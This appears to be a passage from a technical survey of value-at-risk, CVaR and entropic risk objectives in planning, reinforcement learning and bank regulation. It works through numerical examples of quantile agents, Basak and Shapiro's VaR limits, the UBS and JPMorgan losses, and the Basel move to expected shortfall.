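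The last reply is that the agent could break ties by the mean. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, do this for CVaR. They show that several policies can share the best CVaR, and choose the one with the lowest expected cost among them. In tests on four domains, including a road network with real traffic data, this lowered the expected cost, and they report that CVaR stayed optimal. (Their method extends the decomposition by Chow, Tamar and colleagues that Hau and colleagues later showed to be wrong, so this last claim needs some caution.)

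With the same rule, the ten-step agent would take the sure payoff on every remaining step after a catastrophe. But like Manski's tie-breakers, the rule helps only with exact ties. Four gambles give a VaR of 14 and five give 15, so the agent would still gamble five times.

### Would a smaller α help?

At α = 0.009, the ten-step agent refuses every gamble, because even one gamble's 0.01 probability of loss exceeds α. This solves the problem for these gambles. But suppose each gamble instead loses ten million with probability 0.001, which leaves its expected loss unchanged. The agent now gambles nine times, with a 0.90% chance of catastrophe. On average, this plan costs about 90,000, compared with about 50,000 for the original plan at α = 0.05. As with the two loans, for any positive α, some losses are rare enough to fit within it.

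The agent ignores none of the tail only when α = 0, because VaR is then the worst possible outcome. Few agents could use this objective, because nearly every useful action has a tiny chance of disaster. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a self-driving car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.

A small α also requires more data. To be 95% confident that the probability of a loss is below 0.05, an agent needs 59 consecutive trials without a loss. For a probability below 0.001, it needs about 3,000.

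A smaller α works better when large losses are a continuation of moderate ones than when they are isolated accidents. *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* shows that for heavy-tailed losses, ranking options by VaR or by CVaR at sufficiently extreme quantiles gives the same order as ranking them by tail index. The option with the lower VaR loss then also has the thinner tail, so an extreme quantile contains information about the losses beyond it. In the ten-step gamble, however, no outcome lies between a gain of 2 and a loss of a million, so a quantile on one side of that gap gives no information about what is on the other.

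### Taking more risk when behind

The moving level that Li and colleagues describe makes a quantile agent take more risk after poor results, because the agent in effect has a target and all that matters is whether its return is above or below it. An agent that is ahead can reach the target safely, but one that has fallen behind may need to gamble to have any chance of reaching it.

Suppose the ten-step agent has a 2% chance of losing 3 before the first step. Its best VaR is still 15. Without the setback it gambles five times, as before. After the setback it has to gamble eight times to reach 15, which carries a 7.7% chance of catastrophe. The overall probability of missing 15 is

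$$0.98\times 0.0490+0.02\times 0.0773=0.0496 ,$$

which is just within the allowance. So a loss of 3 leads the agent to take three more chances of losing a million.

If the setback is 20 instead of 3, even ten successful gambles would bring the total back only to 0. The best plan is to ignore the runs with this setback, which uses 0.02 of the allowance. That leaves a level of 0.0306 for the other runs, enough for three gambles and a VaR of 13. After the setback, the level is 1, so the agent is as indifferent as it would be after a catastrophe, although it has lost only 20 and has all ten steps left. An engineer who looks for dangerous behaviour only after large losses would miss this case.

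The agents that Jarne Ornia and colleagues study also take more risk when short of resources, but for a different reason. The researchers prove that such an agent ignores how severe the bad outcomes are if its budget is low enough and the deadline close enough. With one answer left, the assistant prefers the extreme answer when satisfaction is below 50 and the moderate answer, which has the highest true mean, when it is above 50. With many answers left, a low budget instead makes it cautious, because it would also lose all its future rewards if the budget ran out. In the researchers' calculations, the assistant stopped choosing the risky answer at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 answers.

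A quantile agent has no such reason for caution once its level has reached 1. Future rewards in a run that will end below the quantile do not affect its objective, so having more steps left only creates more opportunities for damage.

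## What do investors and banks do under a value-at-risk limit?

Investors can use options and other derivatives to get almost any distribution of final wealth they can afford, including one with rare, large losses. This makes financial markets the easiest place to exploit a risk measure that ignores how large the worst losses are.

### The portfolio that maximises a quantile

An investor starts with wealth W₀ and maximises the VaR of wealth at a later date T. The market is complete, so for any payoff that depends on asset prices, there is a trading strategy that produces it. Each possible state of the market at T has a price today, which is the cost of receiving 1 only in that state. Relative to its probability, a payoff after a crash costs more than one after a boom, because most investors want protection against crashes.

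Suppose first that wealth can't fall below zero. To reach a VaR of y, the investor needs y in a set of states with total probability 1 − α. Wealth above y in those states, or above zero in the others, doesn't improve the objective. The cheapest set with that probability consists of the states where the stock market ends highest, so the investor buys a payoff of y in each of those states and nothing in the others.

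If stock prices are lognormal with constant volatility and the interest rate is r, the best VaR is

$$y=\frac{W_0\,e^{rT}}{\Phi\big(z-\kappa\sqrt{T}\big)},\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The market price of risk κ is the stock's expected return above the interest rate, divided by its volatility. With α = 0.05, κ√T = 0.4 and r = 0, the denominator is Φ(1.245) = 0.893. The investor gains 12% with probability 0.95 and loses everything otherwise.

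The 12% comes from giving up all wealth after a crash. The worst 5% of states account for 10.7% of the cost of a sure payoff, so leaving them out saves more than twice as much as it would if cost were proportional to probability.

If the investor can also go into debt, the same trade works on any scale. Each 100 of debt promised in the worst states raises 10.7 today, which buys another 11.9 in all the other states. Starting with 100, the investor can choose among these portfolios:

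| Lowest wealth allowed | Wealth with probability 0.95 | Wealth with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 0 |
| −100 | 124 | −100 |
| −1,000 | 231 | −1,000 |
| −10,000 | 1,305 | −10,000 |

VaR grows without limit as the floor falls, so no portfolio is optimal. An investor who maximises the mean also has no optimal portfolio in this market, because stocks return more than cash on average and borrowing is unlimited. But at κ = 0, where every trade is fair, the mean-maximising investor is indifferent between all portfolios, while the quantile investor still gains 5.3 for every 100 of debt in the worst states.

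The same portfolio maximises the probability of reaching a given wealth by a given date, a problem Browne (1999) solved in *Reaching goals by a deadline*. Browne's policy amounts to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the market ends above some level and nothing otherwise. With the numbers above, an investor who wants to double the money succeeds with probability Φ(0.4), about 66%, and otherwise loses everything. Krabichler and Wunsch (2023), in *Hedging goals*, extend Browne's approach to investors who also care how far they fall short of the goal. More generally, economists can solve many portfolio problems by first choosing the quantile function of final wealth and then finding the cheapest payoff with that quantile function.

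### Investors who keep changing their minds

The investor with the digital option has to stick to the plan until the end. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2020) compares this with the case where the investor can't commit. For the median, the paper derives the committed plan with a floor on wealth. Under this plan, as wealth falls towards the floor, the investor puts an ever larger multiple of the money above the floor into stocks.

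An investor who tries to maximise median wealth but re-plans at every moment does worse. As the deadline nears, this investor's stock holdings grow without limit relative to the wealth above the floor, and median wealth approaches the floor, which is the lowest median possible.

A consistent planner, who takes later choices into account, behaves differently. He et al. consider strategies in which the amount in stocks is a linear function of wealth. For any quantile level below 0.5, the only consistent plan is to hold no stocks. Over a short time ε, a stock's expected gain is proportional to ε, but its random movement is proportional to √ε, which is far larger. Any quantile of the gain below the median is therefore negative over a brief enough period, however attractive the stock is over a year. Above 0.5, the random movement raises the quantile, and no consistent plan exists.

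The median is the only quantile at which they find a consistent plan that holds stocks. Under this plan, the investor protects a minimum wealth and puts the rest into the portfolio with the highest long-run growth rate. A lower minimum always gives a higher median, so α alone doesn't determine how much risk to take, and the investor has to choose the minimum separately.

Extreme choices also appear when an investor chooses a portfolio only once. In *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Utility Models*, De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022) find that a quantile investor's response to a risk-free asset is all or nothing. If the investor puts a share w in one stock whose return has α-quantile q, and the rest in cash at rate r, the α-quantile of the portfolio's return is r + w(q − r). This is linear in w, so the best share is 0 if q is below r and the largest allowed if q is above r.

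### Making money under a VaR limit

Banks and fund managers rarely maximise a quantile. More often they try to earn money while keeping VaR within a limit. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, model such a manager as an investor who maximises expected utility, in the same kind of complete market, subject to

$$P(W_T\ge F)\ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where F is a floor for final wealth. The utility function u has decreasing marginal utility, so the investor does care about large losses.

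Let ξ be the state price per unit of probability, which is high in bad states. Without the limit, the investor would choose wealth so that marginal utility is proportional to ξ. With it, the optimal wealth is

$$W_T=\begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi<\xi_1,\\ F & \text{if } \xi_1\le\xi<\xi_2,\\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi\ge\xi_2,\end{cases}$$

where I is the inverse of u′ and the constant y makes the plan affordable. The lower boundary is ξ₁ = u′(F)/y, and the upper boundary is the value that ξ exceeds with probability exactly α.

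Basak and Shapiro's main example has logarithmic utility, a floor at 90% of initial wealth, α = 0.01, a horizon of one year, r = 0.05 and κ = 0.4. With initial wealth of 100, their formulas give:

| States | Probability | Wealth with the VaR limit | Wealth without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 62% | above 90 | above 101 |
| Middle | 37% | 90 | 45 to 101 |
| Worst | 1% | 40 or less | 45 or less |

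The investor fully insures the middle states and leaves the worst ones uninsured. Insuring a state helps meet the limit in proportion to that state's probability, but insurance costs the most per unit of probability in the worst states. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to leave the worst 1% of states uninsured. Wealth then drops abruptly from 90 to 40 at the boundary between insured and uninsured states.

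The limit makes losses in the worst states larger because insuring the middle states costs money, which leaves the investor with about 11% less wealth in both the good and the worst states. In the settings Basak and Shapiro tried, losses below the floor in the worst states were 1% to 10% larger than an unconstrained investor's.

This increase is fairly small, and the limit cuts the probability that the investor in the example ends below 90 from 28% to 1%. A regulator therefore gets fewer failures, but the largest ones are slightly worse. They also hit everyone at the same time, because the uninsured states depend only on α and the market, not on anyone's preferences or wealth.

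The limit can also lead the investor to gamble before the deadline. When the market has fallen a long way but the floor is still within reach, the investor holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than an unconstrained investor would. If the market recovers, wealth gets back to the floor. If it doesn't, wealth ends below the floor, which the limit allows in some cases. With the numbers above, the investor takes this extra risk halfway through the year if wealth is below about 71, which has a probability of about 0.6%. An unconstrained investor would have about 53 at that point, so the limit has protected wealth until then.

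### Limiting the expected loss instead

Basak and Shapiro propose a different limit, on the present value of losses below the floor:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(F-W_T)^{+}\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

Under a limited expected losses (LEL) constraint, the solution again has three ranges of states. The investor is fully insured in the middle range, but is now partially insured in the worst states and ends up with more wealth there than without any limit. Final wealth no longer jumps at the boundary between these two ranges, so the investor has no reason to gamble near it and never holds a larger share of stocks than an unconstrained investor.

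They compare the two limits by the losses in the worst α share of states. For logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and α = 0.05, losses under the VaR limit are 1.92 times those under an LEL limit of 1% of initial wealth. The ratio is 3.40 with an LEL limit of 0.5% and 1.31 with one of 2%. It ranges from 1.01 to 16.05 across all their settings.

The larger ratios mostly reflect how well a strict LEL limit works, since losses under the VaR limit are at most 10% worse than under no limit. They also depend on ε, and a smaller ε means less wealth in good states. The comparison is still useful because, in several of their settings, Basak and Shapiro chose ε close to the total expected loss under the VaR limit, so the difference is in where the losses fall.

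A limit on expected losses may not restrain someone who doesn't bear them. Armstrong and Brigo showed in 2019 that a trader with limited liability can design digital options that satisfy any VaR or expected-shortfall limit at a single date. The options almost always pay a little, but have a tiny probability of losing an enormous amount. With them, the trader can get as close as desired to the expected utility they would have with no limit.

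### Checking the limit more often

A single limit at the end of the year lets the investor trade freely until then, whereas a bank usually recalculates VaR every day. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) argue in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* that the earlier negative results came from static or dynamically inconsistent models. In their model, where the trader re-evaluates VaR as information arrives, the concerns about greater risk-taking and more frequent extreme losses don't apply.

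Their reply depends on how banks calculate VaR. *CRRA Utility Maximization under Dynamic Risk Constraint* describes the industry practice of using a short window, typically two weeks, and assuming that the trading strategy doesn't change within it. For a position of size A in a stock with volatility σ, the VaR loss over a window of length τ is then about zσ√τ · A, ignoring the small expected gain. A limit ℓ on this loss therefore limits the size of the position:

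$$A\le\frac{\ell}{z\,\sigma\sqrt{\tau}} .$$

With a volatility of 20% a year, a window of 0.04 years and α = 0.01, the VaR loss is 9.3% of the position. A trader with a limit of 5 can hold at most 54 in stocks. The limit also restricts losses beyond the quantile, because with normal returns all losses in the tail grow in proportion to the position. A 15% fall in stocks would cost the trader about 8. If the limit shrinks along with the trader's wealth, the trader has to sell after losses and can't gamble to get back to a floor.

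This argument fails when large price jumps are rare. Suppose a trader sells a contract that earns a small premium but loses a large sum if prices jump, which happens about once in ten years. The probability of a jump within two weeks is 0.4%, so at α = 0.01 the loss doesn't affect the two-week VaR, whatever its size. Over ten years, a jump is 63% likely. Checking more often makes the problem worse, because the probability of a jump is only 0.04% within a day but 9.5% within a year, which is high enough for VaR to reflect the loss. The nested agent in the ten-step gamble failed in the same way. The formula still limits positions in ordinary shares, because daily price movements use up the allowance, but it sets no limit on a contract whose only serious risk is a jump.

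What the trader can do between checks also matters. Basak and Shapiro report that when their constraint applies repeatedly, the optimal policy still insures the middle states and leaves the worst states uninsured. By contrast, *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits* finds that adding a limit at an intermediate date reduces risk-taking in extreme states, and that LEL limits do this better than VaR limits.

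*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013), a draft that still contains open questions, adds jumps to the model with a single limit at the end. Investors demand extra compensation for jump risk, which makes protection in the worst states more expensive and changes the boundary of the uninsured region. In one case, jumps come once a year on average but are priced as if they came 1.5 times a year. The upper boundary ξ₂ then rises from 2.23 to 3.51. An investor who overlooks the jumps and keeps the old boundary violates the limit, leaving about 4.5% of outcomes uninsured instead of 1%.

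If the investor does account for the jumps, the optimal plan in the model moves closer to full insurance, and wealth exceeds that of an unconstrained investor in more of the bad states. This weakens Basak and Shapiro's criticism but doesn't address the problem with short windows, because the limit in this model applies to the whole horizon.

### When everyone has the same limit

In the results so far, constrained investors' trades do not affect prices. But if many of them trade for the same reason, they move the market. Basak and Shapiro find that the presence of these investors raises stock-market volatility when the market is falling and lowers it when the market is rising. They suggest that this could help explain the large losses of banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they do not test it.

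Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, reach a more favourable verdict with a modified version of the model. When half of the investors have a VaR limit, volatility is usually lower and moderate market losses are less likely. The exceptions concern extreme losses:

- At α = 0.05, market returns below −25% become more likely than without any limits. At α = 0.01, with the same floor, they don't.
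- With a very strict floor, at 99% of initial wealth, returns below −30% become more likely even at α = 0.01.
- If investors spend much of their wealth along the way, they find the floor harder to reach after losses. They then take more risk, and the market's lower tail becomes fatter.

In all three cases the cause is the gambling that begins when wealth drops far enough below the floor. Berkelaar and colleagues point out that people who dislike losses relative to some reference point, as in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, invest much as investors under a VaR limit do, cautiously at first and then more boldly once they are behind.

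Links between banks can also increase losses without any gambling. Belhaj, Bourlès and Deroïan (2025), in *Risk-taking in financial networks*, study institutions that own shares in each other and choose their risk so that the probability of default stays at a fixed limit. A rare, large shock hits one institution at a time. Its shares in the others retain some value, so it can survive a somewhat larger loss than it could alone. Each institution therefore takes more risk at the same probability of default, and creditors lose more when it defaults. If the shock also harms the other institutions, the result still holds on average across the network, though not for every institution.

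All of these results come from models. The evidence from actual banks is less clear, because intentions are hard to observe and the VaR figures were often wrong.

### Buying a better VaR with options

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), Jón Daníelsson showed how a bank could use two options to lower its VaR while increasing its risk. The bank buys one option that covers moderate losses and pays for it by selling another that makes extreme losses larger.

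Suppose a bank's trading return is normal with mean zero, and its VaR at α = 0.01 is −3 million. Management wants −1 million. The bank buys protection against all losses beyond 1 million, and sells contracts under which it pays the amount by which losses exceed 3 million. At fair prices, it has to sell about 37 of these contracts to pay for the protection. The probability of losing more than 1 million is now exactly 1%, so VaR is −1 million. But a market movement that would have cost the bank 4 million now costs it 38 million. Movements at least that large happen about once in a thousand periods.

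The mean return stays the same in this version, but it would fall with realistic option prices and trading costs. The bank would then be giving up profit and taking on more tail risk to improve its VaR. The example proves that a bank can do this deliberately and at little cost, but it isn't evidence that any bank has done so.

### Super-senior debt at UBS

The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on the American housing market in 2007 and described the causes in its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008). About half of the loss came from super-senior debt, the safest slices of securities built from mortgages. Holders of these slices lose money only after everyone below them has lost everything, so the slices had the highest credit rating and paid slightly more than UBS's cost of borrowing.

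For many positions, UBS bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Statistical analysis of past prices had suggested that this was enough. The bank's risk systems treated these positions as fully hedged and set their contribution to VaR to zero, so a trading desk could add more of them without using any of its limit. Even unhedged positions contributed little, because UBS calculated their VaR from five calm years of price data for highly rated securities.

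The combined position looks like one a quantile maximiser would choose, with a small steady income and a very large loss in a rare event, but model error better explains why UBS didn't see the risk. The report describes people who believed the loss was practically impossible, and it doesn't describe a plan to hide it beyond the quantile. Expected shortfall estimated from the same five years of data would also have been low.

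Incentives partly explain why the positions became so large. The report criticises bonuses that took little account of risk and did not separate skill from the profit anyone could make with the bank's cheap funding. Traders gained from the extra income each year, and no limit restricted the positions. Positions that a risk model misses can grow without any bad intent, because they use up no limit and are therefore the easiest to expand.

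### A new model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit, and its positions pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit for several days. At the end of the month the bank switched to a new VaR model for the office, which cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million overnight and ended the breach, although the positions had not changed. During the first quarter, the credit portfolio tripled from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

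Staff ran the new model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and JPMorgan's own investigation found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, so the model understated volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

It is harder to establish whether the bank changed the model to escape the limit. The bank had begun work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, and its developers considered the old one too conservative. But emails in the Senate report show that staff expected the new model to end the breach and pressed for its quick approval. Their wish to end the breach may have made them less critical of the new model.

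The size of JPMorgan's loss doesn't by itself discredit VaR, because the published figure covered a single day and the losses built up over months. VaR also wasn't the only warning, since the office exceeded its various risk limits more than 330 times between January and April. A different risk measure would have been just as vulnerable to a spreadsheet error or to managers who ignored the results. UBS's loss is closer to the problem of an ignored tail, while JPMorgan's mainly shows what can happen when the people whose risk a model measures also develop the model.

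### From VaR to expected shortfall

Under the 1996 Basel amendment, large banks could calculate their capital requirements from their own VaR estimates at α = 0.01. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added a second VaR based on a period of market stress. In 2012 it proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, because VaR does not capture the size of losses in the tail. It adopted the change in 2016 and revised the details in 2019.

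Banks that use their own models now have to calculate expected shortfall at α = 0.025. For a normal return with standard deviation σ, this is a loss of 2.34σ, compared with 2.33σ for VaR at α = 0.01. A bank with normal returns therefore needs about the same capital as before, but a bank with rare large losses needs more. For example, a position that loses 100 with probability 0.009 and otherwise loses nothing has a VaR of zero at α = 0.01, but an expected shortfall of 0.009 × 100/0.025 = 36 at α = 0.025.

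The revised rules also deal with some of the failures described above. Banks must calibrate the model to a period of stress, so five calm years of data would not have been enough. They must assume longer holding periods for assets that are hard to sell. For securitisations such as UBS's super-senior debt, they must use a standard formula set by regulators instead of their own models.

Regulators still use VaR to test a bank's model, by counting the days on which losses exceed the model's one-day VaR. A trading desk loses permission to use its own model if its losses exceed VaR on more than 12 days in a year at α = 0.01, or more than 30 days at α = 0.025. VaR suits this test because a count is easy to check, but a model can pass even if it badly underestimates the size of the losses on those days. Expected shortfall is harder to test, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of forecasts.

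Second, banks calculate a one-year VaR at α = 0.001 for the risk that a borrower defaults on a bond or similar asset in the trading book. Third, for ordinary lending, the formula for banks that use their own estimates of default is also meant to give a one-year quantile at α = 0.001. So the Basel rules keep a quantile for loans and bonds that may default, where the quantile's failures are most serious.

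Canada and Japan began to apply the new market-risk rules in 2024, and Switzerland in 2025. The European Commission postponed the start in the EU to January 2027 because it didn't want European banks to face stricter rules than their American competitors. The UK also chose January 2027 for most of its rules, but gave banks that use their own models another year. American regulators proposed their version in 2023 and agreed to revise it after strong opposition from banks. So in October 2026, large banks in the EU, the UK and the United States that use their own models still calculate most of their market-risk capital from VaR.

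## Which changes to the objective protect against extreme losses, and what do they cost?

The ten-step agent that maximises VaR at α = 0.05 gambles five times, however large the possible loss L is. The most common remedy is to maximise CVaR instead. Suppose the agent gambles once and takes the sure payoff of 1 in the other nine steps. Its return is 11 with probability 0.99 and 9 − L with probability 0.01. The worst 5% of outcomes then consist of the loss and 0.04 of the runs that return 11, so

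$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}=\frac{0.01\,(9-L)+0.04\times 11}{0.05}=10.6-0.2L .$$

Never gambling returns 10, so the agent accepts a single gamble only if L is at most 3.

CVaR counts a bad outcome at no more than 1/α times its real probability (20 times here), so the agent may still risk a large loss if it is rare enough. If the loss had probability 0.00001, the agent would risk an L of up to 4,998 to gain 1.

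The number of gambles also matters, because an agent that refuses one gamble may accept ten. At L = 5, one gamble lowers CVaR from 10 to 9.6, but ten gambles raise it to about 12.4. With ten gambles, a run in the worst 5% contains only about 1.09 losses on average, and the other gambles more than make up for them.

Protecting against extreme losses with CVaR lowers the average return. At L = 50, the agent takes a sure return of 10 instead of ten gambles with a mean return of 14.8.

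### How to find the policy with the best CVaR

The formula for CVaR as a maximum over z, given in the first section, comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000). For the best policy it becomes

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R^\pi)=\max_z\Big(z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\,(z-R^\pi)^+\Big).$$

For a fixed z, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below z. Luo and Delage credit Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with the common way of doing this, which adds the reward collected so far to the state. An equivalent version tracks the amount w still needed to reach z. The smallest expected shortfall from time t onwards is then

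$$U_T(s,w)=w^+,\qquad U_t(s,w)=\min_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,U_{t+1}(s',\,w-r).$$

This calculation is almost the same as the one for a target-probability problem, except that the final penalty grows with the size of the shortfall instead of being the same for any miss.

The courier from the section on known environments shows how it works. After a first delivery that is equally likely to pay 0 or 10, the courier chooses between a certain 10 and a 0.8 chance of 20. At α = 0.10:

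| z | Best job after earning 0 | Best job after earning 10 | Expected shortfall | z − shortfall/0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | certain | either | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | risky | certain | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | risky | risky | 9 | −60 |

The best CVaR is 10. The courier who maximises VaR takes the risky job after earning nothing, and so ends with nothing in 10% of runs. The courier who maximises CVaR takes the certain job at that point and always ends with at least 10.

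In the first row, the courier who has already earned 10 is indifferent between the jobs, although the risky one pays 16 on average and the certain one pays 10. CVaR makes an agent indifferent in runs that are sure to end well, unlike a quantile objective, which does so in runs that have gone badly. Breaking ties in favor of the higher mean, as Rigter and colleagues do, does not worsen CVaR and makes the courier take the risky job here.

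The calculation takes more computing than maximising the mean because the agent has to solve it for every z it tries, with the amount w in the state. The result can also have several peaks as z varies, so the agent can't stop at the first one. Hau and colleagues note that researchers have considered this method inefficient because the extra variable is continuous. The main alternative, which tracks the level instead, can give the wrong policy for CVaR.

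### Why CVaR is hard to learn

The CVaR gradient uses only the worst α share of runs, and it is zero if these all have the same return. According to Luo and Delage, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) called the neglect of good runs "blindness to success". Both problems occur in Luo and Delage's maze. An agent that wanders for 100 steps without finding the goal loses 1 at nearly every step, so many early runs end with the same low return, and the rare run that finds the goal isn't among the worst.

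Researchers have tried several ways round this, and Luo and Delage list what each requires:

- Greenberg and colleagues sample dangerous conditions more often than they occur naturally. This needs at least partial control over the environment's randomness, which is usually possible only in a simulator.
- A 2024 method mixes the policy with one that maximises the mean. It helps mainly where both would choose the same action in most states.
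- Kim and Min (2024) train a predictor of whether a run will end in the tail and use it to weight the rewards. In Luo and Delage's tests, their method failed in both the maze and the moon-landing task.
- Return Capping, by Mead and colleagues (2025), uses the fact that −(z − R)⁺ equals min(R, z) − z. For the right z, maximising CVaR is therefore the same as maximising the mean of a return capped at z. The agent can divide the capped return into a reward for each step and learn from every run, but it needs to know z, the VaR of the best CVaR policy.

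With any of these methods, the agent still needs to observe enough losses. At L = 5, it should refuse a single gamble, but it accepts if fewer than 1 in 140 of its trials end in a loss, which has a 22% chance of happening with 1,000 trials. An agent that maximises the mean should accept, and would refuse by mistake only if more than 1 in 7 of its trials ended in a loss.

A different approach is to apply CVaR to the cost of each period instead of the whole run. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, do this for systems that run indefinitely. Their agent learns from one long run and updates three things after every step. It moves a quantile estimate v up or down, depending on whether the latest cost C exceeded it. It then treats

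$$v+\frac{(C-v)^+}{1-\phi}$$

as the cost of that step in a form of Q-learning, where φ is the level for costs, such as 0.95. Finally, it shifts its policy slightly towards the action that now looks best. Because the policy changes slowly, the quantile estimate can keep up with it.

In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, Wang and colleagues' method came closer on average to the best CVaR than an earlier method did, and its recommended actions changed less often. Their convergence result for the policy is only local, meaning that it applies if the policy comes close enough to a locally optimal one late enough in training.

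They also point out that their objective doesn't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. A machine that fails on one random day in a hundred gets the same score as one that fails for a hundred days in a row every 10,000 days. For a company that can survive one bad day but not a hundred in a row, CVaR of the total cost is the better measure.

### Entropic risk

The entropic risk measure gives large losses exponentially more weight. For a parameter β > 0 it is

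$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\beta R}.$$

As β approaches 0 this becomes the mean, and as β grows it approaches the worst outcome. Entropic risk has a simple recursion because the exponential of a sum is a product. If the agent receives r now and R′ later, then $e^{-\beta(r+R')}=e^{-\beta r}e^{-\beta R'}$, so the best value from state s is

$$v_t(s)=\max_a-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\beta(r+v_{t+1}(s'))}.$$

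The agent needs no augmented state, and the nested and static objectives are the same. With discounting, β is also multiplied by γ at each step, so the agent becomes less cautious over time. In the ten-step example, the agent makes the same choice at every step, whatever has happened before, so it doesn't become indifferent after a catastrophe or take more risk when it has fallen behind.

Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, replaces β with a level α. Hau and colleagues define it for returns as

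$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big(\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R)+\frac{\log\alpha}{\beta}\Big).$$

The agent can maximise EVaR by solving the entropic recursion for each β and then choosing the best β. This avoids the flawed decomposition by risk levels while still keeping accumulated reward out of the state.

The next table gives the largest L at which each agent would accept a single gamble. The gamble pays 2 unless it loses L, and the alternative is a sure 1.

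| Objective | Loss has probability 0.01 | Loss has probability 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.05 | no limit | no limit |
| Mean | 98 | 99,998 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 3 | 4,998 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| EVaR, α = 0.05 | no loss accepted | 1.2 |

When the loss becomes a thousand times rarer, the mean and CVaR agents accept a loss more than a thousand times as large, while the entropic agent accepts a loss only about three times as large. Entropic risk therefore protects much better against very rare, very large losses.

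EVaR at α = 0.05 is even stricter than CVaR. In the first column, the agent gambles only if the bad outcome still yields at least 0.70. The adversary can raise the probability of the loss from 1% to 20% under CVaR, but to 77% under EVaR at the same α. Switching from CVaR to EVaR without choosing a larger α may therefore produce an agent that refuses nearly every gamble.

The parameter β is also hard to choose because its value depends on the unit of account. A company that switches from euros to cents has to divide β by 100 to keep the same policy. Sample estimates also depend almost entirely on the worst runs. At β = 1, a run that returns −20 gets about 10^13 times the weight of one that returns 10.

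Marthe and colleagues (2025) use entropic planning to approximate quantile and target-probability policies. They solve the entropic problem, which takes little compute, for many values of β and keep the policy with the best quantile or probability. An entropic agent with positive β never accepts a gamble whose mean is below a sure alternative. In the ten-step example with L = 1,000,000, every β > 0 leads to no gambles. This avoids the catastrophic loss, but the approximation is poor, with a VaR of 10 when the best is 15.

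### Adding something to the quantile objective

Someone who has promised a result in 95% of runs may want to keep the quantile and add a safeguard. With α = 0.05, the ten-step agent then gambles up to this many times:

| Addition | L = 500 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Break ties by the mean | 5 | 5 |
| VaR at α = 0.02 must be at least 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Every run must return at least −600 | 5 | 0 |
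| Mean must be at least 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 must be at least 0 | 0 | 0 |

Breaking ties by the mean removes only the indifference, not the incentive.

Adding a second quantile to the objective reduces the probability of a catastrophe, but the size of the catastrophe still doesn't affect the objective. Adding more quantiles helps only against losses frequent enough to affect the lowest quantile. A buffered quantile has the same limitation unless its band covers the whole tail.

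A hard floor removes the incentive to risk any loss that would take the return below it. The incentive to risk smaller losses remains. At L = 500, the agent still plans five gambles and stops only after a loss, because a second loss would break the floor. The drawback is that some policy must be certain to satisfy the floor, and that policy may be to do nothing, as with the self-driving car that must never crash.

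A constraint on the mean limits tail losses but lets gains elsewhere offset them. At L = 500, each gamble lowers the mean by about 4, so the constraint allows two. If a lucky bonus in one run out of a thousand raised the mean by 10, the agent would go back to gambling five times. The bonus wouldn't loosen a CVaR constraint, because it doesn't fall in the worst 5% of runs. It also wouldn't loosen Basak and Shapiro's limit on expected losses below a floor.

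The agent could instead maximise a weighted sum, such as VaR plus the mean. Each of the first five gambles then adds 1 to VaR and changes the mean by 0.98 − 0.01L, so the agent gambles only if L is at most 198. A windfall elsewhere doesn't change this limit. However, someone has to choose the weights, and the mean requires numerical rewards, so the objective loses a quantile's advantage of needing only a ranking of outcomes.

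### When a limit on expected shortfall fails

These constraints work partly because the agent can't choose the stake. Suppose it can buy any number of contracts at no cost, each of which pays 1 with probability 0.999 and loses 49 with probability 0.001. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of one contract is

$$\frac{0.001\times(-49)+0.049\times 1}{0.05}=0 .$$

The CVaR of a million identical contracts is also 0, but their VaR is a million, so a quantile agent that must keep CVaR at or above 0 can buy any number of them. Each contract has a mean of 0.95, so a constraint on the mean doesn't limit the number either, and the second quantile at 0.02 doesn't limit it. Of the constraints in the table, only the hard floor does, to 12 contracts.

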